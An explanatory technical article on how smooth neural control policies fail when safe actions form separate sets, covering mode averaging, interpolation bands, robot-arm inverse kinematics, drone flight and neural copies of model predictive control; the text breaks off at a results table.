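# Learned control policies when the safe solutions form separate sets

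## What disconnected safe solutions are and how a smooth policy can miss them

A control policy is a rule that maps the measured state of a system to an action, such as a car's position and speed to a steering angle, or a robot's joint angles to motor torques. Engineers can derive this rule from equations or train a neural network to serve as the rule. They can train the network on recordings of a good driver or by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and adjusts the network towards those that earn more reward. This training relies on smoothness in two ways: small changes in the network's input produce small changes in its output, and the training procedure adjusts the network's parameters in small steps. However, some control problems have separate groups of safe solutions with nothing safe between them. For example, a car can pass an obstacle on the left or right,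 but not through the middle. Researchers study when a trained policy chooses an unsafe solution between these groups and what designers can do about it.

### One vehicle and one obstacle

*Policy Bifurcation in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zou, Lyu and colleagues, 2024) starts with the example of a vehicle that drives towards an obstacle in the centre of a road and has to reach a goal region beyond the obstacle. The state is a list of numbers that describes the situation at one instant, here the vehicle's distance along the road, its position to the left or right of the centre line, its heading and its speed. The action is what the policy chooses, in this case the angle of the front wheels. A constraint is a condition that the state must meet at every moment, such as the vehicle not touching the obstacle.

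A system can satisfy its constraints now and still be unable to keep satisfying them. A car heading for a wall two metres away at motorway speed has not hit it yet, but no steering can prevent the crash. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Rao, Jayanth and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard terms for this distinction. The constraint set contains every state that satisfies the constraints at that instant. The viability kernel is the subset of those states from which some policy can keep the system from ever failing, whatever the disturbances. A set of states is control invariant if some allowed action always keeps the system inside it, and the viability kernel is the largest such set within the constraint set.

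The safe action set of a state is the set of actions that, taken in that state, still allow the system to keep every constraint from then on. This set changes as the vehicle moves. A hundred metres from the obstacle, it contains nearly every steering angle, including straight ahead, because there is time to turn later. Close to the obstacle, angles around zero are no longer safe, which leaves a range of left turns and a range of right turns. Each range is a component, a connected piece of the set that no path within the set joins to another piece. "Pass left" and "pass right" are also modes, a looser term for distinct groups of good actions in the same situation.

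Whether the set splits depends on what counts as an action. The picture above assumes that the policy controls only the steering. If the policy also controls the brakes and the vehicle can still stop in time, braking hard is safe with the wheels at any angle, which joins the left turns and the right turns into one component.

Designers can seldom compute the safe action set exactly. *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that building it from a known set of safe states may be intractable, and that the usual substitute, which encloses all the states the system might reach next, gives a set that is too small. This smaller set may omit a narrow region that connects two parts of the true set, so it can be disconnected even when the true set is connected.

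### Actions, routes and parameters

When the vehicle is close to its obstacle, the safe actions in that one state split into separate sets. *ShardNet* (Chung and Kousik, 2026) gives a recent formal version in which the safe outputs of a neural controller form a union of polyhedra (flat-sided convex regions) whose shapes depend on the state. The method assumes only that at least one polyhedron is non-empty in each state. The union can also be connected but not convex, as when two overlapping rectangles form an L. The average of two safe actions can then fall outside the L, but a smooth policy can still move from one to the other by following the bend.

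A connected space can also contain separate routes. The free road around an obstacle is connected, because a vehicle that could turn freely could get from any spot to any other. But the obstacle leaves a hole in that space, and a route to the left of the hole cannot bend gradually into a route to the right without crossing it. Zou and colleagues use the topological term "non-simply connected" for a connected space like this one, in which some loops cannot shrink to a point.

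*Topological complexity of motion planning* (Farber, 2001) proves that a planner can return paths that vary continuously with both start and destination only if the space is contractible, meaning that it can shrink continuously to a single point within itself. If the start is fixed, following the planner's paths backwards from every destination at once shrinks the whole space to the start. A circle has a hole and cannot shrink this way. Taking the shorter way round a circle works until the start and destination are exactly opposite each other, where a tiny shift of the destination switches the path from one half of the circle to the other. Farber also counted how many rules, each continuous on the cases it handles, a planner needs to cover every start and destination. A circle needs two, and a robot arm of n bars moving in a plane needs n + 1, even without obstacles.

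Finally, the safe solutions may be separate sets of controller parameters. The simplest feedback controllers multiply a measurement by a fixed number, the gain, and apply the result. Some gains stabilise the system and others do not, and the stabilising gains can form several separate intervals. A theorem in *Towards a Theoretical Foundation of Policy Optimization for Learning Control Policies* (2022), a survey of gradient methods for control design, limits the number of intervals to n/2, rounded up, for a system with one input, one output and n internal variables. The gap in this case is between whole controllers, and there may be no gap in the actions available in any one state.

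### Three ways to go wrong

Suppose a designer trains the vehicle by behavioural cloning, which is supervised learning to reproduce recorded actions. Two drivers approached the obstacle from the same position, and one steered 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) to the left while the other steered 0.2 radians to the right. A network that gives one action per state and minimises the squared error outputs the mean of the two angles, which is zero, so the vehicle drives straight on. This error is called mode averaging, because the policy's action lies between two modes and belongs to neither. Deleting one driver's records would remove the error. Smoothness does not cause it, since a table with one entry per state would have the same fault.

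A policy can interpolate across states even when no state has conflicting labels. Suppose every driver who starts left of the centre line passes the obstacle on the left, and every driver who starts right of it passes on the right. A continuous policy, whose action never jumps as the state changes, must still change from steering left to steering right as the starting position moves across the road. If it controls only the steering angle, it must steer straight ahead at some position in between. Zou and colleagues observed this in policies trained by reinforcement learning, which had no demonstrations to average. The policies steered left from the left side, right from the right side, and straight ahead near the centre. A discontinuous policy can jump from steering left to steering right and avoid the angles in between.

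The remaining mechanism arises during training, because gradient methods improve a controller through a series of small changes. If every controller along the way has to be stable, perhaps because the trials run on a real machine, the search stays in the interval of gains where it began. *Analysis of the Optimization Landscape of Linear Quadratic Gaussian (LQG) Control* (2021) states that local search methods "typically cannot jump between different connected components". A large enough step could reach another interval, but the local gradient doesn't indicate where one is.

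Training that gets trapped in one component has milder consequences than a collision, because the resulting controller is stable and at worst performs less well than one the search could not reach. Sometimes it performs just as well. In LQG control, the controller sees only noisy measurements of a linear system and tries to keep a quadratic cost low. The stabilising controllers form at most two components. *Towards a Theoretical Foundation of Policy Optimization for Learning Control Policies* explains that every controller in one component has a counterpart in the other with identical input and output behaviour, so it makes no difference which component the search explores.

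Averaging and interpolation are easy to confuse when diagnosing a failing policy, because both make the car drive straight at the obstacle. More consistent demonstrations reduce averaging but do not reduce interpolation.

### How wide the unsafe band is

The damage from interpolation has a minimum size, and a short calculation gives it. The Lipschitz constant L of a policy is the largest ratio of change in action to change in state, so it bounds how steep the policy can be. Take two states in which the policy π chooses safe actions from different components, and any path of states between them. Assume that the safe actions along the whole path keep to two groups, P and Q, which stay at least a distance g apart. Start in the state where the action lies in P and follow the path until the action enters Q for the first time; call that state b. Then go back from b to the last state in which the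 action still lay in P, and call it a. Everywhere between a and b the action lies in neither group, so it is unsafe. Over this stretch the action changes by at least g, while the policy allows a change of at most L times the distance between the two states:

g ≤ |π(b) − π(a)| ≤ L · |b − a|, and therefore |b − a| ≥ g/L.

No path from a to b is shorter than the straight line, so the unsafe stretch has a length of at least g/L.

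Suppose the vehicle is safe only if it steers at least 0.2 radians to the left or right, so the gap is g = 0.4 radians. Even if the policy is very steep, with L = 40 radians per metre of sideways position, the unsafe band is at least 0.4/40 = 0.01 metres wide. If the starting positions are spread evenly over two metres of road, at least 0.5% of them fall inside the band. A policy ten times as steep would cut these minimums to 0.001 metres and 0.05%, but no finite steepness would eliminate the band.

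Tests on random starts easily miss a band of this size. If the band contains 0.5% of starts, a hundred random starts all miss it about 61% of the time, and a tester needs roughly 600 for a 95% chance of hitting it at least once. Zou and colleagues give the same reason for why earlier work had not noticed the problem, since the failing starts in their simulations were less than a centimetre from the road's centre.

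The calculation treats one steering decision as determining the whole manoeuvre. Real controllers adjust the steering many times a second, and far from the obstacle the safe action set has not split yet. A vehicle that starts three millimetres left of centre and steers very slightly left will drift further, to where the policy steers more firmly, and may be well clear of the band by the time the obstacle is close. The share of starts that end in a collision can then be much smaller than 0.5%. It can also be larger if the policy tends to pull the vehicle back to the centre of its lane.

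A close published relative of this bound comes from image generation, where a generative adversarial network (GAN) turns random numbers into pictures through a continuous function. Tanielian, Issenhuth and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Disconnected Manifolds*, considered real data that fall into two equally large groups a distance D apart. A generator with Lipschitz constant at most L that samples both groups equally must turn some of its random inputs into something in between. Their theorem limits the precision α, roughly the share of output that lies within the real groups:

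α + (D / (√(2π) · L)) · exp(−Φ⁻¹(α/2)² / 2) ≤ 1,

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For D/L = 0.5 this caps precision at about 81%. The ratio D/L does the work of g/L, except that the inputs follow a bell curve where the starting positions above spread evenly. The proof relies on the fact that a flat boundary between the inputs for one group and those for the other wastes the least. *Unveiling the Latent Space Geometry of Push-Forward Generative Models* (2022) reasons in the same way about a thin zone around the boundary. Both works are about generators, and the carry-over to control policies is an analogy, though the step from steepness to a minimum width is the same.

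### When a split does no harm

The bound applies only to a policy that uses both components. In the steering example, a policy that always steers 0.2 radians to the left is safe from every start. Its Lipschitz constant is zero, and it has no unsafe band. More generally, a continuous policy can always use one component if that component is available in every state and changes gradually with the state. (Standard mathematical results guarantee that a continuous choice exists when such a component is also closed and convex.) Zou and colleagues draw a policy of this kind, which passes the obstacle on the same side from every start but sends vehicles that begin on the other side on a long detour. Similarly, according to Tanielian and colleagues, a GAN's generator can ignore all groups but one and produce good pictures with little variety.

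*Metrics and continuity in reinforcement learning* (2021) describes the extreme case, where the possible actions are isolated points, such as "left" and "right" with nothing in between. A continuous deterministic policy on a connected state space must then be constant, so it chooses the same side along the entire road.

A continuous policy runs into trouble when no single component of the safe set is available in every state. Suppose a vehicle near the right-hand kerb can no longer get across to the left in time, and one near the left-hand kerb can no longer get across to the right. Every state still has a safe action, which is all that Chung and Kousik assume, but left steering fails at one edge of the road and right steering at the other. Any continuous policy must switch between them somewhere in the middle, and it passes through the unsafe band of actions as it does. Maximising reward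 can cause the same switch where safety does not require it, because the shorter way round depends on the starting position and the learner will tend to use both.

Farber's theorem covers a planner that must handle every pair of start and destination, so it does not determine which of these situations a given vehicle is in. A vehicle that always comes from the same direction and heads for the same goal needs a much less general planner. Whether a safe continuous policy exists depends on the relative positions of the starts, the obstacle and the goal. Zou and colleagues prove that none exists when, for example, the possible starts surround the obstacle and the goal region lies clear of it.

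## A robot arm with two postures for the same point

Engineers usually describe a robot arm's task by where its hand should be, but the motors turn its joints. Forward kinematics calculates the hand's position from the joint angles and has exactly one answer. Inverse kinematics calculates joint angles that bring the hand to a target position, and it often has several answers. In the terms used so far, the target is the state and the joint angles, or posture, are the action. Mode averaging is easy to study on an arm because anyone can compute the correct postures and measure how far a network misses.

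### Two correct postures and their average

Take an arm that moves in a plane and has two links, each one unit long. Let θ₁ be the angle of the first link from the horizontal and θ₂ the bend at the elbow. The hand is then at

x = cos θ₁ + cos(θ₁ + θ₂), y = sin θ₁ + sin(θ₁ + θ₂).

With the angles (0°, 90°), the first link lies flat and the second points straight up, so the hand is at (1, 1). With (90°, −90°), the first link points up and the second lies flat, and the hand is again at (1, 1). The average of the two postures, (45°, 0°), straightens the arm and puts the hand at (1.41, 1.41), 0.59 units past the target.

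The average posture also misses other targets. The two postures are mirror images across the line from the base to the target, so their average is a straight arm along that line. The straight arm's hand is 2 units from the base, so it overshoots a target r units away by 2 − r. The error is small near the edge of the arm's reach and grows to 1.5 units for a target half a unit from the base.

The two postures are separate components of the set of solutions for the target. The arm can switch between them by straightening and then bending the other way, but the hand has to leave the target to do so.

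### Why squared error leads to the average

Suppose the training data contain both postures for the same target. Let t be the recorded posture, m the average of the recorded postures for that target, and f the network's output. Write f − t as (f − m) + (m − t) and square it. The cross term vanishes on averaging, because the deviations m − t average to zero, which leaves

average of |f − t|² = |f − m|² + average of |t − m|².

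The network affects only the first term, which is smallest when f = m. *Mixture Density Networks* (Bishop, 1994) derives this result for networks with unlimited data and flexibility. If the two postures are equally common, the straight arm has an average squared error of 10,125 square degrees. A network that always gave one of the correct postures would have twice that error, 20,250, because it would be exactly right half the time and very far off the other half. Training to minimize squared error therefore favors the straight arm, even though it is wrong.

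Neither more data nor a larger network helps, because more data make the estimate of m more accurate and a larger network can match m more closely. Making one posture rarer reduces the error without removing it. If 90% of the examples show (0°, 90°), the mean is (9°, 72°) and the hand still misses the target by 0.20 units. A very large network could memorise a finite set of examples, but it would still give in-between postures for some targets that lie between an example of one kind and an example of the other.

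Bishop tested this on a simulated arm with links of 0.8 and 0.2 units. He drew 1,000 random pairs of joint angles, computed the hand positions and trained networks to predict the angles from the positions. Networks with 5 to 30 hidden units performed about equally well. The best had a root-mean-square error of 0.0578 units on 1,000 new targets, and the errors were largest where both postures could reach the target. There the predicted angles made the arm straight, as expected from the derivation. The error looks modest because the second link was short and the joint limits kept every target at least 0.82 units from the base, so a straight arm could overshoot by at most 0.18 units.

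### Training on where the hand ends up

Michael Jordan and David Rumelhart (1992), in *Forward Models*, described this as a non-convexity problem. A convex set contains the average of any two of its members, but the postures that reach a target generally do not form one. Their remedy, distal supervised learning, compares hand positions instead of joint angles.

Training has two stages. The learner first moves the arm at random and trains a network to predict the hand's position from the joint angles. Squared error works for this forward model because each posture gives only one hand position. In the second stage, another network takes a target and outputs a posture, and training reduces the distance between the target and the resulting hand position. The forward model provides the gradient for this training because it predicts how changing each joint angle would move the hand. Training can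 tolerate some inaccuracy in the forward model if the learner measures the error on the real arm.

With this loss, both correct postures have an error of zero and the straight arm has an error of 0.59² ≈ 0.34, so the loss does not favour the average. The gradient is still zero at the straight arm, because turning either joint slightly moves the hand sideways and not towards the target. But this point is unstable, because bending the elbow a little in either direction and turning the shoulder to match brings the hand closer. A small disturbance is therefore enough for training to move on to one of the two postures, and which one it reaches depends on where the network started.

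Current work replaces the learned forward model with the arm's exact equations. *MorphIK* (2026) credits Habekost and colleagues with a loss based on these equations and explains that it lets a deterministic network settle on a single posture instead of averaging postures.

Even with distal learning, a continuous network that learned one posture for targets on the left and the other for targets on the right would interpolate between them, so the arm would straighten and overshoot for some targets in between.

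### Predicting several postures at once

Bishop's own solution was to predict a probability distribution over postures. A mixture density network outputs the parameters of several bell curves, and for a target x and a posture t with two joint angles, the predicted density is

p(t | x) = Σᵢ αᵢ(x) · (1 / (2πσᵢ(x)²)) · exp(−|t − μᵢ(x)|² / (2σᵢ(x)²)).

Here μᵢ is the centre of bell curve i, σᵢ is its width, and αᵢ is its share of the probability, with the shares adding up to one. Training minimises the sum of −ln p(t | x) over all examples, which makes the recorded postures as probable as possible.

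A single bell curve fitted to the postures (0°, 90°) and (90°, −90°) must be centered on their average and wide enough to cover both. Two bell curves remove the averaging because each can be narrow and centered on one posture. With widths of 5°, they give each recorded posture about 275 times the density that the best single curve does.

On the same simulated arm, a mixture density network with two bell curves reduced the root-mean-square error from 0.0578 to 0.0053. *Solving inverse problems using an EM approach to density estimation* (Ghahramani, 1994) also proposed fitting a density for inverse problems with non-convex solutions, and one of its three case studies was an arm.

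The designer still has to extract one posture from the mixture. The mean of the mixture is Σᵢ αᵢμᵢ, which for two equal shares is (45°, 0°) again. Bishop points out that an ordinary least-squares network computes this same function, so taking the mean loses the benefit of the mixture. Taking the centre of the curve with the largest share gives a posture that reaches the target. The shares and centres vary continuously with the target, but the output jumps from one posture to the other where two shares cross. A smooth network followed by this choice is therefore a discontinuous policy, which is why Zou and colleagues later gave their driving policy a mixture output.

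The designer also has to choose the number of curves. Bishop advises using at least as many as there are separate postures, and in his preliminary experiments extra curves did no significant harm.

### Generative networks for larger arms

Many industrial and research arms have seven joints, one more than the six numbers needed to specify the hand's position and orientation. The extra joint lets the elbow swing while the hand stays still, so the solutions form continuous families. Zhang, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling (2026) note in *Generalized Inverse Kinematics via Conditional Flow* that the solutions may also fall into several disconnected groups. A mixture of bell curves is an awkward way to describe such a set.

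Generative networks take a random vector as an additional input, and different vectors give different postures for the same target. In *IKFlow*, Ames, Morgan and Konidaris (2021) used a normalizing flow, a chain of invertible functions that turns normally distributed noise into postures. Like Bishop, they trained it to make the recorded postures as probable as possible. On the seven-joint Panda arm, it did considerably better than a mixture density network with 125 bell curves. Across ten arms and parts of arms, its average position error ranged from 0.36 mm, for one with four joints, to 7.72 mm, for the Panda, and it produced 100 postures in less than 9 milliseconds. An earlier flow by Kim and Perez, which used a second network to approximate the forward kinematics, had errors in the range of centimetres, according to *CycleIK* (2023).

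Zhang and colleagues use flow matching, which is more surprising given the derivation above because it trains with squared error. Training blends a recorded posture Y with a random vector Z to give X = (1 − s)Z + sY, where s runs from 0 (pure noise) to almost 1. The network receives X, s and the target, and learns to predict Y. Its best prediction is the average of all the postures that could have produced X. At s = 0 this is the plain average, which for the two-link arm would be the straight posture. But the sampler moves only part of the way towards this prediction before the network makes another. The new point usually lies closer to one posture than to the other, so the next average gives that posture more weight. By the end, the predictions lie close to a single posture.

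A sampler that took only one step would return the straight arm. Zhang and colleagues therefore train a second network for one-step sampling, using pairs of random vectors and the postures that the slower sampler made from them. Each input then has a single label, so the network does not average different postures. *MorphIK* adds its hand-position loss only in the second half of the flow because early predictions tend to be poor, which fits the same reasoning.

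Like the image generators that Tanielian and colleagues studied, these networks turn some random inputs into outputs that fall between the groups. Such failures can be detected with little computation by using forward kinematics. Zhang and colleagues compute where each generated posture puts the hand, and if the hand misses the target by more than a threshold, they generate a second posture and keep the better of the two.

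The average position errors below are for seven-joint arms, using postures taken directly from the network. The Franka Research 3 is the successor to the Panda.

| Method | Arm | Average position error |
|---|---|---|
| Normalizing flow, Ames and colleagues | Panda | 7.72 mm |
| Diffusion, Zhang and Jiao | Franka Research 3 | 4.90 mm |
| Flow matching, Zhang and colleagues | Franka Research 3 | 4.73 mm |
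| Graph diffusion, 2026 | Panda | 3.47 mm |

The second row is from *IKDiffuser* (Zhang and Jiao, 2025), whose network starts from noise and removes it step by step. The last is from *Whole-Body Inverse Kinematics with Graph Diffusion* (2026), which also reports that its method clearly outperformed networks trained by plain regression. The rows come from different tests, so they do not give a strict ranking. The gap between 4.90 and 4.73 mm is smaller than the standard error of either number.

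The remaining millimetres of error matter little in practice, because a numerical solver can start from the network's posture and correct it. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, this correction brought about 98.5% of samples from each of the two middle methods to within 0.1 mm, roughly the mechanical repeatability of many industrial arms. Zhang and Jiao's main reported error, less than 0.0048 mm, was also measured after such a correction. The averaged posture of the two-link arm would be a much worse starting point, because the gradient gives the solver no direction to move in when the arm is straight.

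A network can also have a low position error without finding all the postures, since one that always gave the same correct posture would score well. Ames and colleagues measured coverage separately and found a trade-off between accuracy and coverage. Reducing the spread of the random inputs to a quarter of normal cut the position error by about 30% but made the coverage score about 150% worse.

### One posture for every target

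A hand that follows a moving target needs a sequence of postures without jumps, which independent random samples do not provide. Zhang and Jiao steer the sampler towards the previous posture. *MimicIK* (2026) gives the network the current joint angles and has it predict a change from them. Predicting a change is also easier because, for small movements from a known posture, the relation between joint motion and hand motion is nearly linear, and the average of two solutions of a linear equation is also a solution.

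But an arm that moves in small steps from a posture that suits the first target may reach a joint limit before it gets to the last. Zhang and colleagues tested this on tasks such as opening doors and lifting objects with two hands. When they chose the first posture with a numerical solver given only the first target, the robot could complete the sequence from 24% of the valid starting postures. The share was 58% when they used their network, which took the whole sequence as input.

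Small steps also make the posture depend on the past. Hauser (2016), in *Continuous Pseudoinversion of a Multivariate Function*, gives the example of a robot that reaches forward for a cup, retraces the path of its hand, and may finish with its elbow or shoulder in a different position than at the start. Baker and Wampler (1988), in *On the Inverse Kinematics of Redundant Manipulators*, studied when this can't happen. A tracking method returns the arm to the same posture after every closed path of the hand only if it amounts to an inverse function, a fixed rule that assigns one posture to each target.

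Ideally, such a rule would also be continuous. *Expansion-GRR* (2024) calls a smooth rule of this kind a global redundancy resolution. For the two-link arm without joint limits, always bending the elbow the same way works for every target except the base. For many arms, no continuous rule exists. For example, no continuous rule can give joint angles for every direction in which a hand can point. These directions form a sphere, so the rule would map this sphere continuously into the space of joint angles. Each joint angle is a point on a circle, and in a space built from circles every sphere can shrink to a point. Forward kinematics would turn this into a way of shrinking the sphere of directions to a point within itself, which is impossible. The argument holds for any number of rotating joints.

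*Complexity of the forward kinematic map* (2017) states that most arms used in practice have no continuous inverse. It counts how many regions, each with its own continuous rule, are needed to cover every combination of starting posture and target, much as Farber did for planners.

Joint limits can rule out a continuous inverse even on a simple arm. Bishop's arm can reach targets on one side of its workspace only with the elbow up, and targets on the other side only with the elbow down. Suppose a target moves from one side to the other at a constant distance from the base, short of full reach. A continuous rule would have to straighten the arm at some point, and the hand would overshoot the target. Any rule that is exact for all of Bishop's targets must therefore jump, as the output of his mixture density network does. Training only on elbow-up examples would avoid the jump, but the arm would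 miss the targets that it can reach only with the elbow down.

Where jumps are unavoidable, a designer can still choose where to put them. Hauser's method covers the workspace with a grid of connected points and picks a posture for each point, minimizing the number of neighbouring pairs of postures that a continuous motion cannot join. The remaining breaks show where the hand cannot pass smoothly. When only the hand's position mattered, the Kinova Jaco arm had a continuous rule for essentially its whole workspace, which Hauser attributes to three joints that can turn without limit. The Atlas robot had one almost everywhere except above its shoulder and head.

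The map can change completely with the task. With the gripper of a Baxter robot facing forward, Hauser's team found many breaks in front of the robot. These breaks explained why the robot had contorted so much when reaching into shelves at the Amazon Picking Challenge, a contest in packing objects. With the gripper facing down, the team found no breaks anywhere in front of the robot. It used these results to design the robot's workspace for the 2017 contest.

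## Neural copies of planners: drone flight and model predictive control

Engineers usually use a planner, an algorithm that searches for a good sequence of actions, to choose a path through space. The search often takes too long for a machine that is already moving, so they run the planner in advance on many situations and train a network to reproduce its plans. A planner can return several good plans for one situation, just as an arm can reach one target in several postures, and a network trained on squared error then averages them.

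### A drone that predicts three trajectories

Loquercio, Kaufmann and colleagues (2021), in *Learning High-Speed Flight in the Wild*, taught a quadrotor drone to fly through forests and ruins using only its onboard cameras and computer. They trained it entirely in simulation, where the expert planner had a complete 3D map, the drone's exact state and as much time as it needed. The network that learned from this planner received only a noisy depth image, the drone's velocity and orientation, and the desired direction of flight.

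The expert plans one second ahead. It gives each trajectory τ a cost c(τ), which grows with the distance from a reference path and with closeness to obstacles. The drone counts as a sphere of radius r = 0.2 m, and whenever the nearest obstacle is at a distance d of less than 2r, the cost rises by 1,000 · (4 − d²/r²) per second. The expert then treats cheap trajectories as probable ones:

P(τ) = exp(−c(τ)) / Z,

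where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. With a tree straight ahead, this distribution has one peak to the left of the tree and another to the right.

Nobody can calculate Z for a forest, but the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm can draw samples without it. The algorithm changes the current trajectory at random, accepts every change that lowers the cost, and accepts a change that raises the cost by Δ with probability exp(−Δ). The expert draws 50,000 trajectories this way, making the random changes larger in stages. A large change can move the trajectory from one side of a tree to the other without passing through the very high-cost trajectories in between, as a series of small changes would have to. The expert discards all trajectories that collide and keeps the three with the lowest cost as training examples.

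A network with a single output would aim between these examples. If one trajectory passes a metre to the left of the trunk and another a metre to the right, their mean runs into the trunk. Loquercio and colleagues therefore had the network output three trajectories, each with an estimate of its collision cost, and trained them with a relaxed winner-takes-all loss that Rupprecht and colleagues had proposed:

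loss = Σᵢ Σₖ αᵢₖ · |eᵢ − nₖ|².

Here eᵢ are the expert's trajectories and nₖ the network's. For each expert trajectory, the closest network trajectory is the winner and gets the weight α = 0.95, while the other two get 0.025 each. (The formula printed in the article instead looks for the closest expert trajectory to each network trajectory, which could leave one of the expert's trajectories without a winner. The text describes the version given here.)

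Suppose the expert's examples pass the tree at −1 m and +1 m. The network trajectory that wins the left example settles at the weighted average of both, (−0.95 + 0.025)/0.975 ≈ −0.95 m. This is only 5 cm closer to the tree than the left example, whereas a single output trained with squared error would be a full metre closer. A third trajectory that wins neither example weights both equally and settles at 0 m, inside the tree. With strict weights of 1 and 0, it would receive no training signal from this situation, and a trajectory that never won in any situation would never improve.

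The collision estimates handle these leftover cases. The network learns them from the true collision costs of its own trajectories, so it can give a high cost to a trajectory that it has placed inside a tree. In flight, the drone keeps the candidates whose estimated cost is within about 5% of the lowest and follows the one that needs the least control effort. If the drone has begun to swerve right, continuing to the right usually takes less effort than turning back, so small changes in the image seldom reverse the choice. Engineers call this dependence on the current choice hysteresis. Selecting one candidate also makes the policy discontinuous, as it does with Bishop's mixture network.

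### How fast the drone could fly

The team made 56 flights with a real drone in places not used in training. In forests and snowy mountains, it did not crash at average speeds of 3 and 5 m/s. It succeeded in 8 of 10 flights at 7 m/s and in 60% at 10 m/s. Earlier systems with comparable hardware had averaged at most 2.29 m/s in similar surroundings. In an aircraft hangar, the drone flew through a gap about 0.8 m wide in all six attempts, while a commercial drone failed in all three of its attempts.

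When Loquercio and colleagues trained a version with one candidate trajectory instead of three, it performed worse in simulation, which they attribute to averaged trajectories that collide with obstacles. Other changes also lowered performance, including a large drop when colour images replaced depth images, so the three candidates explain only part of the drone's success.

The expert itself limited the top speed. At 10 m/s and above, it often found no collision-free trajectory even with a perfect map, because few of the trajectories it sampled were feasible. Delay also matters, because the on-board computer needed 41.6 milliseconds to turn an image into a plan, and at 10 m/s the drone covers about 0.4 m in that time.

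Loquercio and colleagues saw an opportunity for model-free methods, which include most reinforcement learning, because they need no hand-built expert. These methods have no conflicting examples to average, but they can still interpolate, as the driving policies of Zou and colleagues did. In 2021 the designers fixed the drone's speed in advance, but later research, including *Learning Speed Adaptation for Flight in Clutter* (2024), has studied how to choose it.

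### Conflicting examples from an optimiser

Model predictive control (MPC) chooses each action by solving an optimisation problem. The controller uses a model to predict how the system would respond to different sequences of actions over a short horizon. It looks for the sequence that minimises an objective function while satisfying the constraints, applies the first action, and repeats the process from the new state. *Efficient representation and approximation of model predictive control laws via deep learning* (2018) describes the usual method for copying MPC with a neural network, which is to solve the problem for many random states and train the network to minimise the mean squared error between its output and the solver's first action.

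This method suits linear systems with a quadratic cost and linear inequality constraints. Under standard conditions, each state then has exactly one best action, which changes continuously with the state.

An obstacle removes both properties. Suppose a vehicle is x metres to the right of the centre of the road and plans the sideways move u that minimises u². To clear the obstacle, it must finish at least one metre from the centre, so |x + u| ≥ 1. If x lies between −1 and 1, the vehicle can move right by 1 − x or left by 1 + x, and the smaller move is towards the nearer side. The best u therefore jumps from −1 to +1 as x increases through zero, and at x = 0 both moves are equally good.

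A perfect solver would produce consistent examples everywhere except at x = 0, and a continuous network trained on them would fail only by interpolating in a narrow band around that state.

Practical solvers make the problem much wider. Most of them are local: they start from an initial guess and improve it until no small change helps. Both moves pass this test for every x between −1 and 1, and the solver typically finds the one on the side where its guess lay. With random guesses, the state x = 0.3 appears in the data sometimes with u = 0.7 and sometimes with u = −1.3. If a share p of the solutions go right, the mean action is

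p(1 − x) − (1 − p)(1 + x) = 2p − 1 − x,

which takes the vehicle to the position 2p − 1. This is inside the obstacle for every p strictly between 0 and 1. Even if 90% of the solutions go right, the vehicle finishes at 0.8 m, which is 20 cm too close. The solver has thus turned a jump at a single state into averaging across the whole width of the obstacle.

Controllers often warm-start the solver by using the previous solution as the next initial guess. This keeps the choice of solution steady within one run, but two runs that reach the same state from different sides can still produce different training labels for it.

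A designer can remove the conflict by selecting one solution consistently. Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen (2026), in *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, assume such a choice, which they call a fixed solution branch. They design the MPC to tolerate errors of up to ε in its actions and then derive conditions under which a network's error stays below ε. If the network reproduces its training examples to within ε_D, every state needs a training example no further away than

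(ε − ε_D) / (L_MPC + L_NN),

where L_MPC and L_NN are Lipschitz constants of the MPC and the network. The example must also come from the same region in which the MPC's action varies smoothly.

These conditions can hold for a network that always passes on the right, but they can hold on both sides of a jump only if ε is at least half the size of the jump. A continuous network has almost the same output just left and just right of the jump, so on one side it is wrong by half the jump or more. For the vehicle above, half the jump is one metre, which is the distance from the edge of the obstacle to its centre. An MPC that tolerated such errors would have to keep the vehicle much further from the obstacle.

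### Training on the objective instead of the labels

Another way to avoid conflicting labels is to drop them and train the network to minimise the same quantity as the MPC. Distal supervised learning applies the same principle to the arm. The objective scores moving left and moving right separately and heavily penalises driving into the obstacle, so training no longer favours the average of the two.

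*Imitation Learning from Nonlinear MPC via the Exact Q-Loss* (2023) uses the cost of taking the network's action first and acting optimally afterwards as the training loss. Computing this loss requires solving an optimisation problem, which may be non-convex, for every new sample. A version that needs less computation replaces this problem with a convex quadratic one. On one constrained nonlinear system, networks trained with these losses violated the constraints significantly less than networks trained by behavioural cloning, at a comparable control cost.

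*MPC-Net* (2019) instead minimises the control Hamiltonian, which is the immediate cost of an action plus the action's effect on the estimated future cost. Its policy contains several sub-networks, or experts, and a gating network that weights their outputs. If training scores only the weighted blend, each expert may be poor alone as long as the blend is good. *MPC-Net* avoids this by requiring each expert's own output to minimise the Hamiltonian. *Imitation Learning from MPC for Quadrupedal Multi-Gait Control* (2021), which trains one network for several gaits of a four-legged robot, similarly uses a loss that makes the experts compete.

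In the obstacle example, competition would let one expert specialise in moving left and another in moving right. But *MPC-Net* still outputs a blend of their actions, so the vehicle drives into the obstacle when the gating network gives both experts about equal weight.

Training on the objective can even reward interpolation. If the starting positions are spread evenly between −1 and 1, a policy that always passes on the right has an average cost of 4/3, while one that always takes the nearer side has an average cost of 1/3. A steep continuous network can achieve nearly all of this reduction by switching sides near the centre, and it incurs the collision penalty only in the narrow band where it switches. If that band contains 0.5% of the starts, the collision penalty has to exceed about 200 before always passing on the right has the lower average cost. By comparison, the highest cost of any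 safe move in this example is 4.

### Copying all the solutions with a diffusion model

In *Diffusion-Based Approximate MPC*, Marquez Julbe, Nubert and colleagues (2025) kept the conflicting labels and trained a diffusion model to reproduce the whole distribution of those labels. Zhang and Jiao used the same kind of network for arm postures, but here it generated whole plans for bringing the hand of a seven-joint KUKA arm to a given position and orientation by commanding joint velocities.

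The team randomised the solver's initial guess at the start of each run and warm-started it after that, which produced varied solutions. The team removed the 5% of solutions that failed to reach the target. One dataset contained 55.5 million plans. A second, with a spherical obstacle in the middle of the workspace, contained 33.9 million.

The table compares the MPC, a network trained on squared error, and the diffusion model. A run counts as successful if the hand ends within 20 mm and 5.7 degrees of the target. The position errors are averages over successful simulated runs. The last column gives the share of simulated runs in which the arm entered the obstacle by no more than 1% of the obstacle's 20 cm radius.

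| Controller | Success in simulation | Success on the robot | Position error | Obstacle respected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
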